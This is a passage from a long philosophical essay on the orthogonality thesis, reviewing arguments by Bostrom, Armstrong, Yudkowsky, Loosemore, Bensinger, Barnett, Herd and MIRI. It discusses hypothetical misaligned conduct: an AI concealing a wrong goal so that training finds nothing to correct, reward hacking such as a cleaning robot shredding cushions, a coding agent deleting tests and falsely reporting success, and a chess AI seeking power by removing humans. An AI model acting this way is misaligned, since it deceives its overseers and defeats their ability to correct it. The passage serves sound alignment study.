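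Bostrom doesn't have to settle this. The man may be an excellent planner, able to find the best surgeon in the country, work out which clinics operate on Tuesdays and talk his way to the front of the queue. He may lack some sensitivity to reasons that full rationality requires, but he could still be intelligent. Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, an agent could plan flawlessly and lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

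The man also has no sense of proportion about his own pain, so he is a useful model for the warehouse agent. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on an AI safety wiki, quotes Hume's more extreme remark that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

But because the definition is so narrow, Mitchell, or Müller and Cannon, could accept everything Bostrom says about instrumental intelligence and still doubt that it can grow to a dangerous level by itself. We imagine the man in Parfit's example as clever partly because we imagine him as like us in everything except his attitude to future Tuesdays.

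### One planner with two opposite goals

The most direct argument for the thesis is to describe an agent of which it is plainly true. Suppose a simple planner has a list of possible actions, a model that predicts the results of each, and a utility function. For each action *a* it calculates

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

where *s* stands for each possible outcome, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the planner does *a*, and U(*s*) is the utility of the outcome. It then takes the action with the highest total.

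Suppose this planner is in charge of the paperclips and is considering three actions. If its goal is full shelves, it assigns a utility of 1 to a full warehouse, 0.5 to a half-full one and 0 to an empty one. If its goal is empty shelves, it assigns them 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively.

| Action | Probability of full | Probability of half full | Probability of empty | Expected utility, wanting full shelves | Expected utility, wanting empty shelves |
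|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order more stock | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Hold a sale | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If the goal is full shelves, ordering more stock has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.85, so the planner places an order. If the goal is empty shelves, it holds a sale. A programmer only has to swap the 1 and the 0 to turn one planner into the other. The estimates of the supplier's reliability and customers' response to a sale stay the same.

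Making the planner more intelligent would mean giving it better estimates and a longer list of actions. The list might now include using a second supplier, which would help fill the shelves, or giving boxes to schools, which would help empty them. Neither improvement would change the planner's goal.

Armstrong says the thesis is trivially true for an agent built like this. Arbital gives a less technical argument. If aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would also remember to eat and do the scientific research that led to better factories. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reach the same conclusions.

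The wiki article distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any achievable goal, there is some possible agent design that pursues it. The strong form adds that the agent needs no special twist or defect, so the only difficulty it faces is that of the goal itself. Neither form covers impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

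The large number of possible minds is not enough to support the thesis. If it implies that some minds want paperclips, it presumably also implies that some believe 2 + 2 = 5. The planner example avoids this objection. A planner that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would keep miscounting its boxes, but wanting empty shelves causes no such mistakes, because the preference plays no part in the planner's predictions.

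The planner's goal is easy to change because it is stored as a separate part of the program, but many systems have no such part. Armstrong notes that neural networks, evolved programs and humans aren't built around a utility function. Some designs also restrict which goals a system can have. According to Arbital, an agent called AIXI-tl can only have goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be easy to give it the goal of a high reading on the stock counter, but hard to give it the goal of having actual boxes.

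A discussion of the LessWrong forum post *orthogonality is expensive* also distinguishes between building a system for any goal and building one that can switch goals while it runs. The little planner allows both, but Bostrom's thesis requires only the first.

### Armstrong's route from ideal agents to possible ones

Armstrong wants to show that the thesis also holds for agents that could exist in the physical world. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of the best possible maximiser of a reward signal. AIXI maximises whatever signal it receives, so it could be given any measurable goal, such as keeping shelves full or keeping them empty. But no computer could run AIXI, and the versions that a computer could run in theory need impractical amounts of computing power.

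He next imagines asking a super-agent like AIXI, which has some goal G, to design an AI that could run in our world and would achieve G. Because its intelligence is unlimited, the super-agent would design the most effective AI possible. Although the super-agent itself can't exist, its design could still work for a real machine.

Armstrong then lists what someone must accept to deny the thesis for a goal G. They must believe that no efficient algorithm with that goal can exist in the real world, that no course of training or evolution could produce one, and that a being with unlimited resources would fail to design one. A determined human society would also have to fail, even with a million years to try. Finally, they must believe that a rich society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so, which Armstrong thinks goes against everything we know about human nature.

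Few people would want to defend such strong claims for a goal as simple as paperclips. But the thought experiment is weaker than it looks, because the agent that best serves a goal needn't share it. The manager who looks after the stationery company's stock does it for a salary. Similarly, the super-agent might find that the most effective paperclip-maker is an AI that wants something else and makes paperclips to get it.

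Armstrong partly avoids this problem through his definition of a goal. He counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so the salaried manager does have the goal of keeping 1,000 boxes. This definition is good enough for predicting her behaviour on an ordinary working day, but it blurs the line between final and instrumental goals, and the thesis is about final ones. A manager who keeps the stock for her salary will stop if the company tells her to and still pays her, whereas an agent whose final goal is to keep the boxes has no such reason to stop.

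Armstrong has separate arguments about the AIs that people could actually build. He points out that human motives range from those of religious saints to those of serial killers, and that a digital copy of a person's brain would have that person's goals. Builders could extend the range by pairing an AI that wants to survive with a simple monitor that punishes it for lack of progress, much as a gunman can make a hostage fill in forms without changing how clever the hostage is.

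He argues against the view that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a small set of goals, because designers who wanted some other goal G would see this coming and do their best to prevent it. He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If people connected it to an AI of human ability with the goal G, that AI could ask what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that best served G. Together, the two systems would amount to a superintelligent agent with the goal G.

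The oracle argument is probably the best of these. It has the same structure as the warehouse planner example, with one machine making the predictions and another making the choices. To reject it, a critic would have to argue that nobody could build an oracle, or that any machine intelligent enough to be one would refuse to help with a foolish goal. The second reply assumes that the oracle already has values of its own, which is what the critic was trying to prove.

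For AIs that people could build, Armstrong defends only a weaker version of the thesis, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. He adds that the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals.

### Possible, easy, likely or actual?

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least four claims:

1. Highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal are possible.
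2. They are no harder to build than agents with sensible goals.
3. They are likely to exist.
4. Present methods of building AI produce them.

The arguments so far support the claim about possibility, and support it well if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. Some doubt remains about the very highest levels of intelligence. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital's article, thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high, even for agents half as efficient as the best, though for those he would at least say "very likely". He also thought that if the thesis failed for some goals, it was much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. On his view, if the thesis is false, that is more likely to be bad news than the good news critics often assume, because it might mean that nobody could build a powerful AI that cared about people.

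The arguments give much less support to the claim about building. Changing two numbers in the small planner is easy, but its programmer has already decided what counts as full. Arbital's strong form is about how hard it is for an agent to pursue a goal, not how hard it is for people to build the agent. Bostrom expects simple goals to be easier to install than human-like values, which does bear on building, but this may not hold for systems that learn from human writing.

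Whether such agents are likely depends on what people try to build and how they go about it. Counting possible designs is little help in predicting which will be built when the people choosing among them want a particular kind. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, illustrated this with aeroplanes in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, because only one combination has every window closed, but nobody concludes that airlines will fly with open windows.

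Garfinkel accepts the thesis as a claim about what is possible in principle. He disputes the idea, often associated with it, that developers will first create something very intelligent and then have to find a goal for it before it is too late. He argues that in practice a system's goals and abilities usually take shape together. In a thermostat, for example, a metal strip expands and cuts off the current at a certain temperature. The strip makes the device act as if it wanted a steady temperature and also enables it to keep one.

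He gives the example of developers who train a house-cleaning robot by rewarding it for removing dust. The robot will tear open cushions to get at the dust inside and throw out dusty valuables. The developers will see this in simulation long before the robot becomes superintelligent, and nobody will want to buy it. To make a robot worth selling, they first have to find better ways of conveying what people want from a cleaner.

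This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build a paperclip maximiser by accident. It applies less well to goals that merely look right. Garfinkel mentions an AI that plans cities, whose mistakes would be harder to spot than a ripped cushion. Its developers might put it to work without noticing that its goal differed slightly from the one they intended. He also grants that someone might build a destructive system on purpose.

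The last of the four claims is about what today's training methods produce, and no argument about possible minds can settle that. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the standard disaster scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values, which evolution never produced. That might be a good objection to a forecast, but it doesn't refute the claim about which minds are possible.

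Some critics accuse people who worry about AI of defending the claim about possibility when challenged and then relying on the claim about likelihood. They call this a motte-and-bailey argument, after a medieval castle whose defenders lived in a pleasant but exposed courtyard (the bailey) and retreated to a tower on a mound (the motte) when attacked. The word "orthogonal" makes it easy to move from the first claim to the second, because many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". If intelligence and goals were uncorrelated, knowing how intelligent an agent was would tell you nothing about its goals, which is a far stronger claim than Bostrom's.

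The charge is partly right. Armstrong opens his paper with a list of brilliant scientists, including the humane Darwin, the vindictive Newton and the murderer Ted Kaczynski, to suggest that intelligence and ethics vary independently. A few famous names are very weak evidence about whether the two are correlated. But Bostrom and Armstrong both state plainly that their arguments are about what is possible, so the problem is more with how people use the thesis than with the thesis itself.

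Tarsney draws only a cautious conclusion from the premise that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. He argues that, if most goals favour seeking power, people shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that a very capable agent won't seek it. This argument doesn't require an estimate of how common bad goals are. Anyone who claims that disaster is probable also needs evidence about how people will build and train such agents.

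### Is wisdom a separate property?

In *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), the computer scientist Edward Chang uses the thesis to argue that wisdom about goals is distinct from intelligence. He defines intelligence as accepting a goal and optimising within it, and wisdom as asking whether that goal should be optimised at all. Wisdom in this sense is close to the third kind of restraint in the warehouse, where the manager rings head office before reordering something the company no longer sells.

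Chang argues against what he calls the intelligence-completeness thesis, the view that a sufficiently intelligent system will act wisely. On this view, such a system would look far ahead, consider everyone affected and avoid irreversible losses, because all of these affect whether it reaches its goals. Chang replies that the orthogonality thesis is true, and that it would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. He concludes that "wisdom must be installed, not deduced".

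His argument depends heavily on his definitions. If intelligence means accepting a goal, then questioning the goal is by definition not part of intelligence, and someone like Mitchell will reject that definition. The appeal to orthogonality shows at most that a system could have intelligence without wisdom. It doesn't show that developers must add wisdom separately, because the two might usually develop together in training.

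Chang also gives the example of a user who tells a coding agent to clean up a repository, the store of files that makes up a software project. The agent deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. Chang thinks it was intelligent enough to carry out the task but not wise enough to know what to leave alone. But nobody who asks for a tidy repository wants the tests deleted, so the agent may have misunderstood the request, and a more intelligent one might not have. The forty-year stock of unwanted paperclips is a clearer example of intelligence without wisdom, because there the agent does exactly what the company asked.

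Chang's evidence from existing systems is more useful. He notes that language models have become far more capable in three years but still flatter their users and use tools unsafely. This suggests that greater ability doesn't remove such faults by itself, though it may still affect them. Chang concedes that smarter systems do, on average, deal better with long-term consequences and the people affected, and that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom isn't sharp.

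Chang proposes a separate layer of software that would examine an objective before the agent pursued it. The layer would check the objective's time horizon, whose interests it includes and whether it risks anything irreversible, and could then revise the objective, refuse it or refer it to a person. He leaves formulas for these checks and tests of them to later work. The layer would also need considerable intelligence, since objecting to a forty-year lease on a paperclip warehouse, for example, would require predicting that there will be no demand for the paperclips.

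## If an AI understands what we meant, why might it not do it?

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent can understand its instructions perfectly and still have some other goal. The thesis doesn't explain how engineers who wanted an obedient machine could end up with such an agent. Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued about this in 2006, using the example of a machine that learns about happiness from smiling faces.

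### The smiling faces

Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that engineers should give intelligent machines "unconditional love for all humans". The engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into much more intelligent machines as their values. The more intelligent machines would be rewarded when people were happy and penalised when people were unhappy.

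Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), used the proposal as a warning in a draft book chapter. He asked whether the learned rule would count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, a superintelligence following the rule might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys. The AI would seem to work well while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people.

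In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called it contradictory to assume that a machine could be clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face. He had also told Yudkowsky that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a system that recognises human expressions more accurately than a person does.

Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart. But in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), he distinguished telling them apart from classifying them as Hibbard would. A photograph of a smiling woman and a drawing of a smiley contain different pixels, so any computer can detect the difference. Whether both count as smiles depends on the rule the machine has learned, and several rules may fit the examples it learned from.

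| Image | Trainers' label | Rule A: a person is smiling | Rule B: a face shape has an upturned mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling person | Smile | Smile | Smile |
| Frowning person | Not a smile | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| Boat | Not a smile | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| Molecular smiley | None given | Not a smile | Smile |

Both rules match every label, so the trainers can't tell from the machine's answers which one it has learned. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky counts the possible rules. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. Each labelled image halves the number of ways that remain, but even a billion labels would leave an enormous number. A learning program succeeds only because it favours some rules from the start, a tendency called inductive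 bias, and it may not favour the rule its trainers have in mind.

The essay also retells a story, which Yudkowsky says may not be true, about a neural network the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then sorted another 100 photographs correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. A bigger network could have made the same mistake, because the same photographs and labels could be used to train a cloud detector.

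A superintelligence would presumably work out what Hibbard had wanted. In his first email in the exchange, Yudkowsky argued that this would come too late. The AI doesn't get to review its code and reject it if it does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." By the time the machine understood Hibbard, the learned rule would already determine what it valued. People's frowns would still count against its plan, but the smileys would vastly outnumber them.

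By then Hibbard had changed his proposal so that the machine would keep learning what happiness was, with people's agreement reinforcing its definition. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with agreement, since the machine could fill space with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" He added in 2008 that even a perfect smile recogniser would be unsafe, because a machine that maximised real human smiles could permanently wire people's faces into smiles. This is a separate objection, because smiles are a poor substitute for happiness however accurately a machine recognises them.

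Hibbard's best point is that better engineering might bring the learned rule close enough to the intended one. Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. Current image models are fooled by some altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person, but they can still be reliable enough for real use, and AIs with alien motivations might be too. Even so, Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to keep a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power. An image model mostly handles the pictures people give it, whereas a powerful maximiser would search for whatever its rule scored most highly.

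### Loosemore's nanny

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, sides with Hibbard and tries to show that a family of disaster stories is incoherent. The "nanny" is a machine that puts everyone on a dopamine drip to make them happy, a story Pinker later criticised. In a variant, the machine rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore remarks that we would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, yet the people who tell these stories call the machine superintelligent.

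He thinks they are all imagining the same kind of machine, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. It stores its knowledge as symbols, each standing for something identifiable in the world. It joins the symbols into statements, gives each statement a degree of truth and derives new statements by fixed rules. Its goals are also statements. It breaks them into subgoals and picks the plan with the highest expected utility.

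Loosemore argues that the stories also depend on a hidden assumption, the "doctrine of logical infallibility". Under this doctrine, once the machine has reached a conclusion, it never treats signs that the conclusion is absurd as evidence that its own reasoning went wrong. The machine can still be uncertain about outcomes and conclude, for example, that a plan has a 70% chance of working.

A superintelligence would have many reasons to doubt its reasoning. Its more abstract symbols have fuzzy meanings, new information can overturn what it believes, and its probabilities may be wrong. Its engineers may have changed its reasoning program with unexpected effects. It also has limited time, so it has to cut its searches short, and its answer may depend on where it stopped.

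Loosemore then imagines the programmers reminding the nanny that its reasoning can go wrong, and telling it that a plan so contrary to their intentions is a perfect example. The story requires the nanny to reply, "I don't care." Loosemore concludes that the nanny would have to know it was fallible and act as if it weren't, a contradiction that no coherent intelligence could tolerate.

He contrasts this machine with one built from many weak constraints, which he calls a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence. It has many small elements, most of which may not represent anything in particular. Each element keeps adjusting its state to fit the ones it is connected to, and the system settles into an arrangement that satisfies most of the constraints fairly well. In a warehouse agent of this kind, the instruction to keep 1,000 boxes would be one influence among thousands. The price of guards, the expressions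 on the staff's faces and everything the agent had learned about ordinary warehouses would also affect the plan, and using armed guards would conflict with nearly all of these influences.

Because goals would work in the same way, Loosemore expects that no single badly written statement could lead such a system to disaster. He counts humans as about seven billion existing examples, and says there are no general intelligences of the logical kind. He predicts that a logical AI would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as a swarm.

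The design Loosemore defends includes checking code that would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had objected that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check before acting would do the rewiring before it checked. That is a fair question about a machine with a firm rule to ask first, but Yudkowsky was discussing one whose goal was to maximise the programmers' satisfaction. Such a machine would ask them only if asking was the best way to satisfy them.

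The doctrine of infallibility runs into a similar difficulty. Suppose the nanny's final goal is to have as much dopamine as possible in human brains. It could be wrong about whether the drip will work, and a sensible nanny would run a trial first. But the programmers' complaint is that they gave it the wrong goal. The nanny can agree with them, because the mistake was theirs and its own reasoning was sound. It also has no reason to rebuild itself as a more balanced system, which would presumably produce less dopamine.

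Suppose instead that the AI's goal is to bring about whatever the programmers mean by happiness. Its choice of the drip then rests on a conclusion about what they mean, and their horror is overwhelming evidence that the conclusion is false. Loosemore is right that a machine with this goal would have to be stupid to carry on.

### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, had already answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in 2013. In it, Loosemore said that a machine too confused to tell pleasing people from drugging them also wouldn't know which end of a weapon to point at the enemy, so it would never become powerful.

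In Bensinger's reply, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", the narrator asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. He reasons that the genie must have been too stupid to understand him, too weak to help or full of hatred. None of these fits a superintelligence that nobody designed to be cruel, so he concludes that the disaster can't have happened. He overlooks the possibility that the genie understood what he meant but didn't care about it.

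So far this is the same point as Russell's reply to Brooks, that a machine may know about a harm without counting it as one. Bensinger also considers the obvious remedy, telling the machine to do what we mean, and argues that the machine would understand this instruction too late. He expected a superintelligence to grow out of a much simpler "seed" that improved itself. Programmers would have to give the seed its aims before it was clever enough to interpret "do what we mean", and they couldn't ask the superintelligence how to write those aims, because it wouldn't exist yet.

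The programmers might give the seed a rough test of good behaviour to work towards, such as their approval. But if the test was slightly wrong, the seed would grow into a superintelligence that fitted the wrong test. It would see the error better than anyone but have no reason to correct it. Bensinger accepts that making the seed care about the programmers' real intentions would solve the problem, but he thinks the difficulty lies in finding a way to do that.

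He also doubted that interpreting people's words would be an easier target than their values, because working out what sentences mean in general might be ten thousand separate problems. This part of the essay has held up least well, since language models learned to interpret ordinary requests without anyone first producing a general theory of meaning.

Bensinger's reply refutes Loosemore's assumption that a machine that understood its makers' mistake would want to correct it, and with it the prediction that a badly designed AI would repair itself. Bensinger accepts that a dangerous machine would understand us, and his reply doesn't refute Loosemore's claim that engineers needn't build a mind around one explicit goal. His essay assumes that programmers would write a utility function by hand, which he said ten years later seemed false.

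Still, weak constraints don't guarantee good values. A 2017 MIRI research agenda points out that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't then find contraceptives abhorrent. Humans are Loosemore's own seven billion examples, and they can understand the process that shaped them without adopting its supposed purpose. The comparison is imperfect, because natural selection has no intentions and never gave anyone instructions, whereas engineers can train an AI on instructions from the start. But it shows that a mind can be very sensitive to context and still keep its existing drives.

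### What language models changed

Developers of language models reverse the order that Bensinger expected. They first train a model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then train it to follow instructions, often by rewarding the answers people prefer. By the second stage, it already has a good grasp of what people mean. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky applauded a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

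In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that people at MIRI should therefore see alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend) as somewhat easier than they used to. He was addressing what he called the value identification problem, the task of producing an explicit function that measures how good or bad any outcome is. An AI that merely understood our values wouldn't provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent when asked. Barnett did not accuse people at MIRI of believing that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values.

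GPT-4 answered ethical questions sensibly and generally did what Barnett meant, so he thought people would soon be able to describe an outcome to a model and get a judgement about as good as an ordinary person's. This wouldn't make any AI care about the judgement. But Barnett thought MIRI had expected it to be hard both to specify what people value and to get a machine to pursue it, and that the first had turned out to be much easier.

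Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought it would be hard to put anything in particular into its preferences. Human values are complicated, so those preferences would need a great deal of detail, and they don't gain that detail just because the machine's predictions contain it. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help if the rest of the machine could work. He admitted that MIRI hadn't foreseen GPT-4 and so hadn't worded its older explanations to prevent this misunderstanding.

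Barnett objected that he had never said otherwise. Another commenter summarized his point in a way he accepted as fair. If values are complicated, a machine is very unlikely to come to care about the right ones by chance, but a program can now pick them out with a very short instruction, such as "ask GPT what's good". A critic responded that a program could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered, and that nobody thinks telephones brought us closer to safe AI.

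The telephone comparison is a little unfair. A language model built into the agent could have the background to a decision, which a stranger on the phone would lack, and could comment on thousands of decisions a minute. That would make it practical to check every plan. But the agent would still have to accept the model's judgments and not look for plans that the model would wrongly approve.

They also disagreed about how good the judge would have to be. Barnett thought it only had to match an ordinary person, since Yudkowsky's own parables were about ordinary judgements. In one, a man wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. Others wanted a much higher standard for a powerful optimiser. A judge that wrongly approved one bad plan in a million would be excellent for vetting a manager's ideas, but an agent that searched through a billion bad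 plans would find about a thousand that passed.

### Can training correct a wrong goal?

In the same discussion, Bensinger explained why he expected preferences to be harder to get right than beliefs. He said that reality "bites back" when an agent has false beliefs. A warehouse agent that misjudges delivery times will run out of stock whatever its final goal is, and learning to reason better about deliveries will probably help it with prices too. An agent that reasons well but has the wrong final goal gets no similar correction. He also argued that an agent with half of our values is under no pressure to acquire the other half.

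A critic answered that training penalises whatever its designers choose to penalise. If half the examples are about good conduct, training penalises bad conduct as much as bad arithmetic, and its corrections become finer as the model's mistakes become smaller. In reply, Bensinger imagined developers who try to build an AI that maximises the amount of diamond in the universe but accidentally produce one whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. If that AI believes that making diamonds is the best way to achieve its goal, it will behave exactly like the AI they intended, and training will have nothing to correct.

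This is a real gap in the critic's argument, but only if training has already produced an AI with a long-term goal of its own and the insight to hide it. Another participant asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and didn't share them. The question was fair, because good conduct in training is some evidence about a system's motives, though it isn't conclusive.

A more technical comment probably comes closest to the central issue. As a model's picture of the world improves, many kinds of goals become easier to specify in terms of what it knows, including the wrong ones. Training can more easily pick out "what the directors want", but also "what the directors will sign off on". A better understanding of the world therefore doesn't by itself determine whether training finds the intended goal more easily than the wrong ones.

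### Who had said what

Part of the quarrel was about history, and each side can find support in the older writings. Barnett cites a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares, also of MIRI, discussed the Disney scene where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. *Magical Categories* supports Barnett even more, because Yudkowsky writes there that the real problem is "one of communication", meaning that people have to convey the boundaries of a category such as "good".

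Yudkowsky says plainly in his emails to Hibbard that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smile. The 2017 agenda says it isn't sufficient to build a system intelligent enough to work out the intended goals. Soares begins *The Value Learning Problem* by saying that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", though the program may fit our intentions poorly.

Barnett seems right that MIRI's writers thought it would be hard to specify human values, and that language models have made it much easier to get at least a rough specification. His critics are right that those writers never expected an AI to obey just because it understood. A year later, Barnett said that he had worded the essay carelessly but hadn't changed his mind. He restated his point as one about how AI behaves, saying that around 2015 many people expected a general AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal rigidly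 and literally, but language models usually carry out an instruction as the user meant it.

### Using understanding as the target

In *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (2023), Seth Herd looks for a position between Mitchell's and MIRI's. Mitchell used the phrase "fallacy of dumb superintelligence" in the Munk debate to describe the mistake of imagining a superintelligence without common sense. Herd traces the phrase to Loosemore. He agrees with MIRI that understanding a wish doesn't make a machine want to grant it, but he thinks engineers can use that understanding as a target by connecting the system's goals to concepts it has already learned.

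Earlier writers had ruled this out because they feared that a learning system might become superintelligent very suddenly, which would make it reckless to let it learn anything before it had the right goals. Herd argues that neural networks improve fairly predictably, at least below human level. Engineers could therefore pause training and set a system's goals once it understood human values reasonably well but was still too weak to stop them.

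One of Herd's three examples is the familiar method of training a language model on human judgements of its answers. A fairly small number of judgements can shape its behaviour widely because the model already has well-formed concepts for them to pick out. Herd doesn't think this is enough by itself. Another example is to build an agent around a language model and state its goals in ordinary English, so that it pursues them with all the context a reader would bring to the words.

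The last is a plan by the researcher Steven Byrnes for AI systems with a separate component, called a critic, that evaluates their thoughts. Engineers would get the system to think about a concept such as human flourishing and record which of its internal units became active. They would then set the critic to value that pattern of activity. If this worked, the system's final goal would be human flourishing as the system understood it.

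Herd's proposal answers Bensinger's timing problem well, because the seed AI would no longer have to be given its goals before it could understand them. It also keeps the best part of Loosemore's argument, because a goal drawn from a rich, learned concept would include much of its context, and nobody would have to write the goal as a formula.

But engineers would still have to pick out the right concept, and Yudkowsky's smiling-faces problem could return. A system thinking about human flourishing may also be thinking about what people praise when they talk about flourishing. Both concepts would be active together in almost every example, so the engineers might attach the critic to the wrong one. Herd himself promises only a loose initial fit with human values under conditions like those in training. He leaves open whether the fit would survive further learning, unfamiliar situations or changes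 the system made to itself.

### MIRI's view in 2025

MIRI's researchers are far more pessimistic in *The Problem* (2025). They believe a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction. They don't find a model's good answers on an ethics test very reassuring, because an AI can give the answers its developers want without having human values.

They divide the problem into outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal for an AI, and inner alignment, which means getting any particular goal into it at all. They consider both unsolved but inner alignment more fundamental. They think we are not even close to a disaster in which a superintelligence follows a badly worded goal, because nobody knows how to make it pursue the goal it is given.

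MIRI's main reason is that developers train modern AI systems by repeatedly adjusting them until they behave well, and can't inspect the goals this produces. MIRI compares the process to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants but gave us a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste once led people to good nutrition but now leads them to junk food. Similarly, MIRI expects training to produce goals that only roughly match the intended ones and diverge from them as the AI gains new options.

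This is a serious reason not to infer an AI's goals from its good behaviour. It is weaker support for the flat prediction that systems trained this way "won't wind up pursuing the objectives they're trained to pursue". Developers can explain things to a language model, test it on unusual cases and stop training halfway to correct it, though they may not do these things well enough. Natural selection couldn't do any of them with our ancestors. The statement also makes smiley-style misunderstandings less central to the case for alarm, so even complete success at specifying human values would only partly reassure MIRI.

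### What following the intended meaning would settle

Suppose developers train the warehouse agent to do what the directors mean by "keep at least 1,000 boxes". It won't fill the shelves with boxes of one paperclip each or hire armed guards to protect an ordinary stock, and it may ask before doing something unusual. That would prevent most of the disasters in the older stories, and the agent would apply some of the directors' sense of proportion without their having to write it down.

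The directors still couldn't be sure why the agent behaved so well. It might be motivated to do what they intended, or only to do what had earned approval in training. Both motives would produce the same behavior until the action most likely to earn approval differed from the one the directors intended. Today's models sometimes describe an action as wrong and then take it, so the directors would also have to watch what the agent did.

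People may also have no intention for the AI to follow, because they never considered the case. Yudkowsky points out that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether switching off a brain-damaged patient's life support is murder, since nobody there faced the question. A very capable agent would find many options that its employers had never considered. It could ask them, but their answer might depend on how it described the choice, and if it asked about everything, it would save them little of the work of running the warehouse.

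Sometimes people mean exactly what they say. If the managing director is terrified of thieves and sincerely wants armed guards around the paperclips, an agent that follows only his intended meaning will hire them. To tell him that armed guards are too much, the agent would have to give some weight to its own judgement.

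## Would a superintelligence see that its goal was pointless and change it?

An agent that gave weight to its own judgement might go beyond objecting to armed guards and ask whether the stock was worth keeping at all, as the human manager does when she rings head office. A superintelligence that could do this would presumably notice that a planet is worth more than the paperclips one could make from it. Müller and Cannon think the usual argument for fearing such a machine convinces people only because they imagine the machine as brilliant in one step of the argument and narrow-minded in the next.

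### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. An agent with any level of intelligence can have any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore threatens the survival of humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but say that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. One premise is that we would lose control of a superintelligence, which people expect because they imagine general intelligence like ours, only far greater. The other is the orthogonality thesis, a claim about goals that concerns instrumental intelligence. If they are right about the change in meaning, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true.

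If general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence as one part, the orthogonality thesis would cover only that part of the machine's mind, and the rest might still change its goals.

The argument would be valid if "intelligence" meant the same thing throughout. Suppose it always means general intelligence. People with general intelligence sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. A defender of the orthogonality thesis would have to say that a superintelligence couldn't reflect on its goals, wouldn't bother to, would never revise them, or would revise them and carry on as before. Müller and Cannon think each of these claims would need "very substantial new arguments".

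Suppose instead that "intelligence" always means instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon then doubt that the machine would escape our control. Programs already play chess and Go better than any human, but they deal only with the game and threaten nobody. Omohundro imagined a chess computer whose goal is to play as well as possible, and which realises that it would do better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and no humans in the way. To realise this, it has to stop thinking about chess moves and consider the world around the chessboard.

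Müller and Cannon call this moving between frames, where a frame is the set of things an agent treats as relevant to a problem. An adult does it when she lets a small child win at chess because the point is for both of them to enjoy the game. A general does it when she gives up a battle to win the war, while a foot soldier looks only for the best way to carry out his orders.

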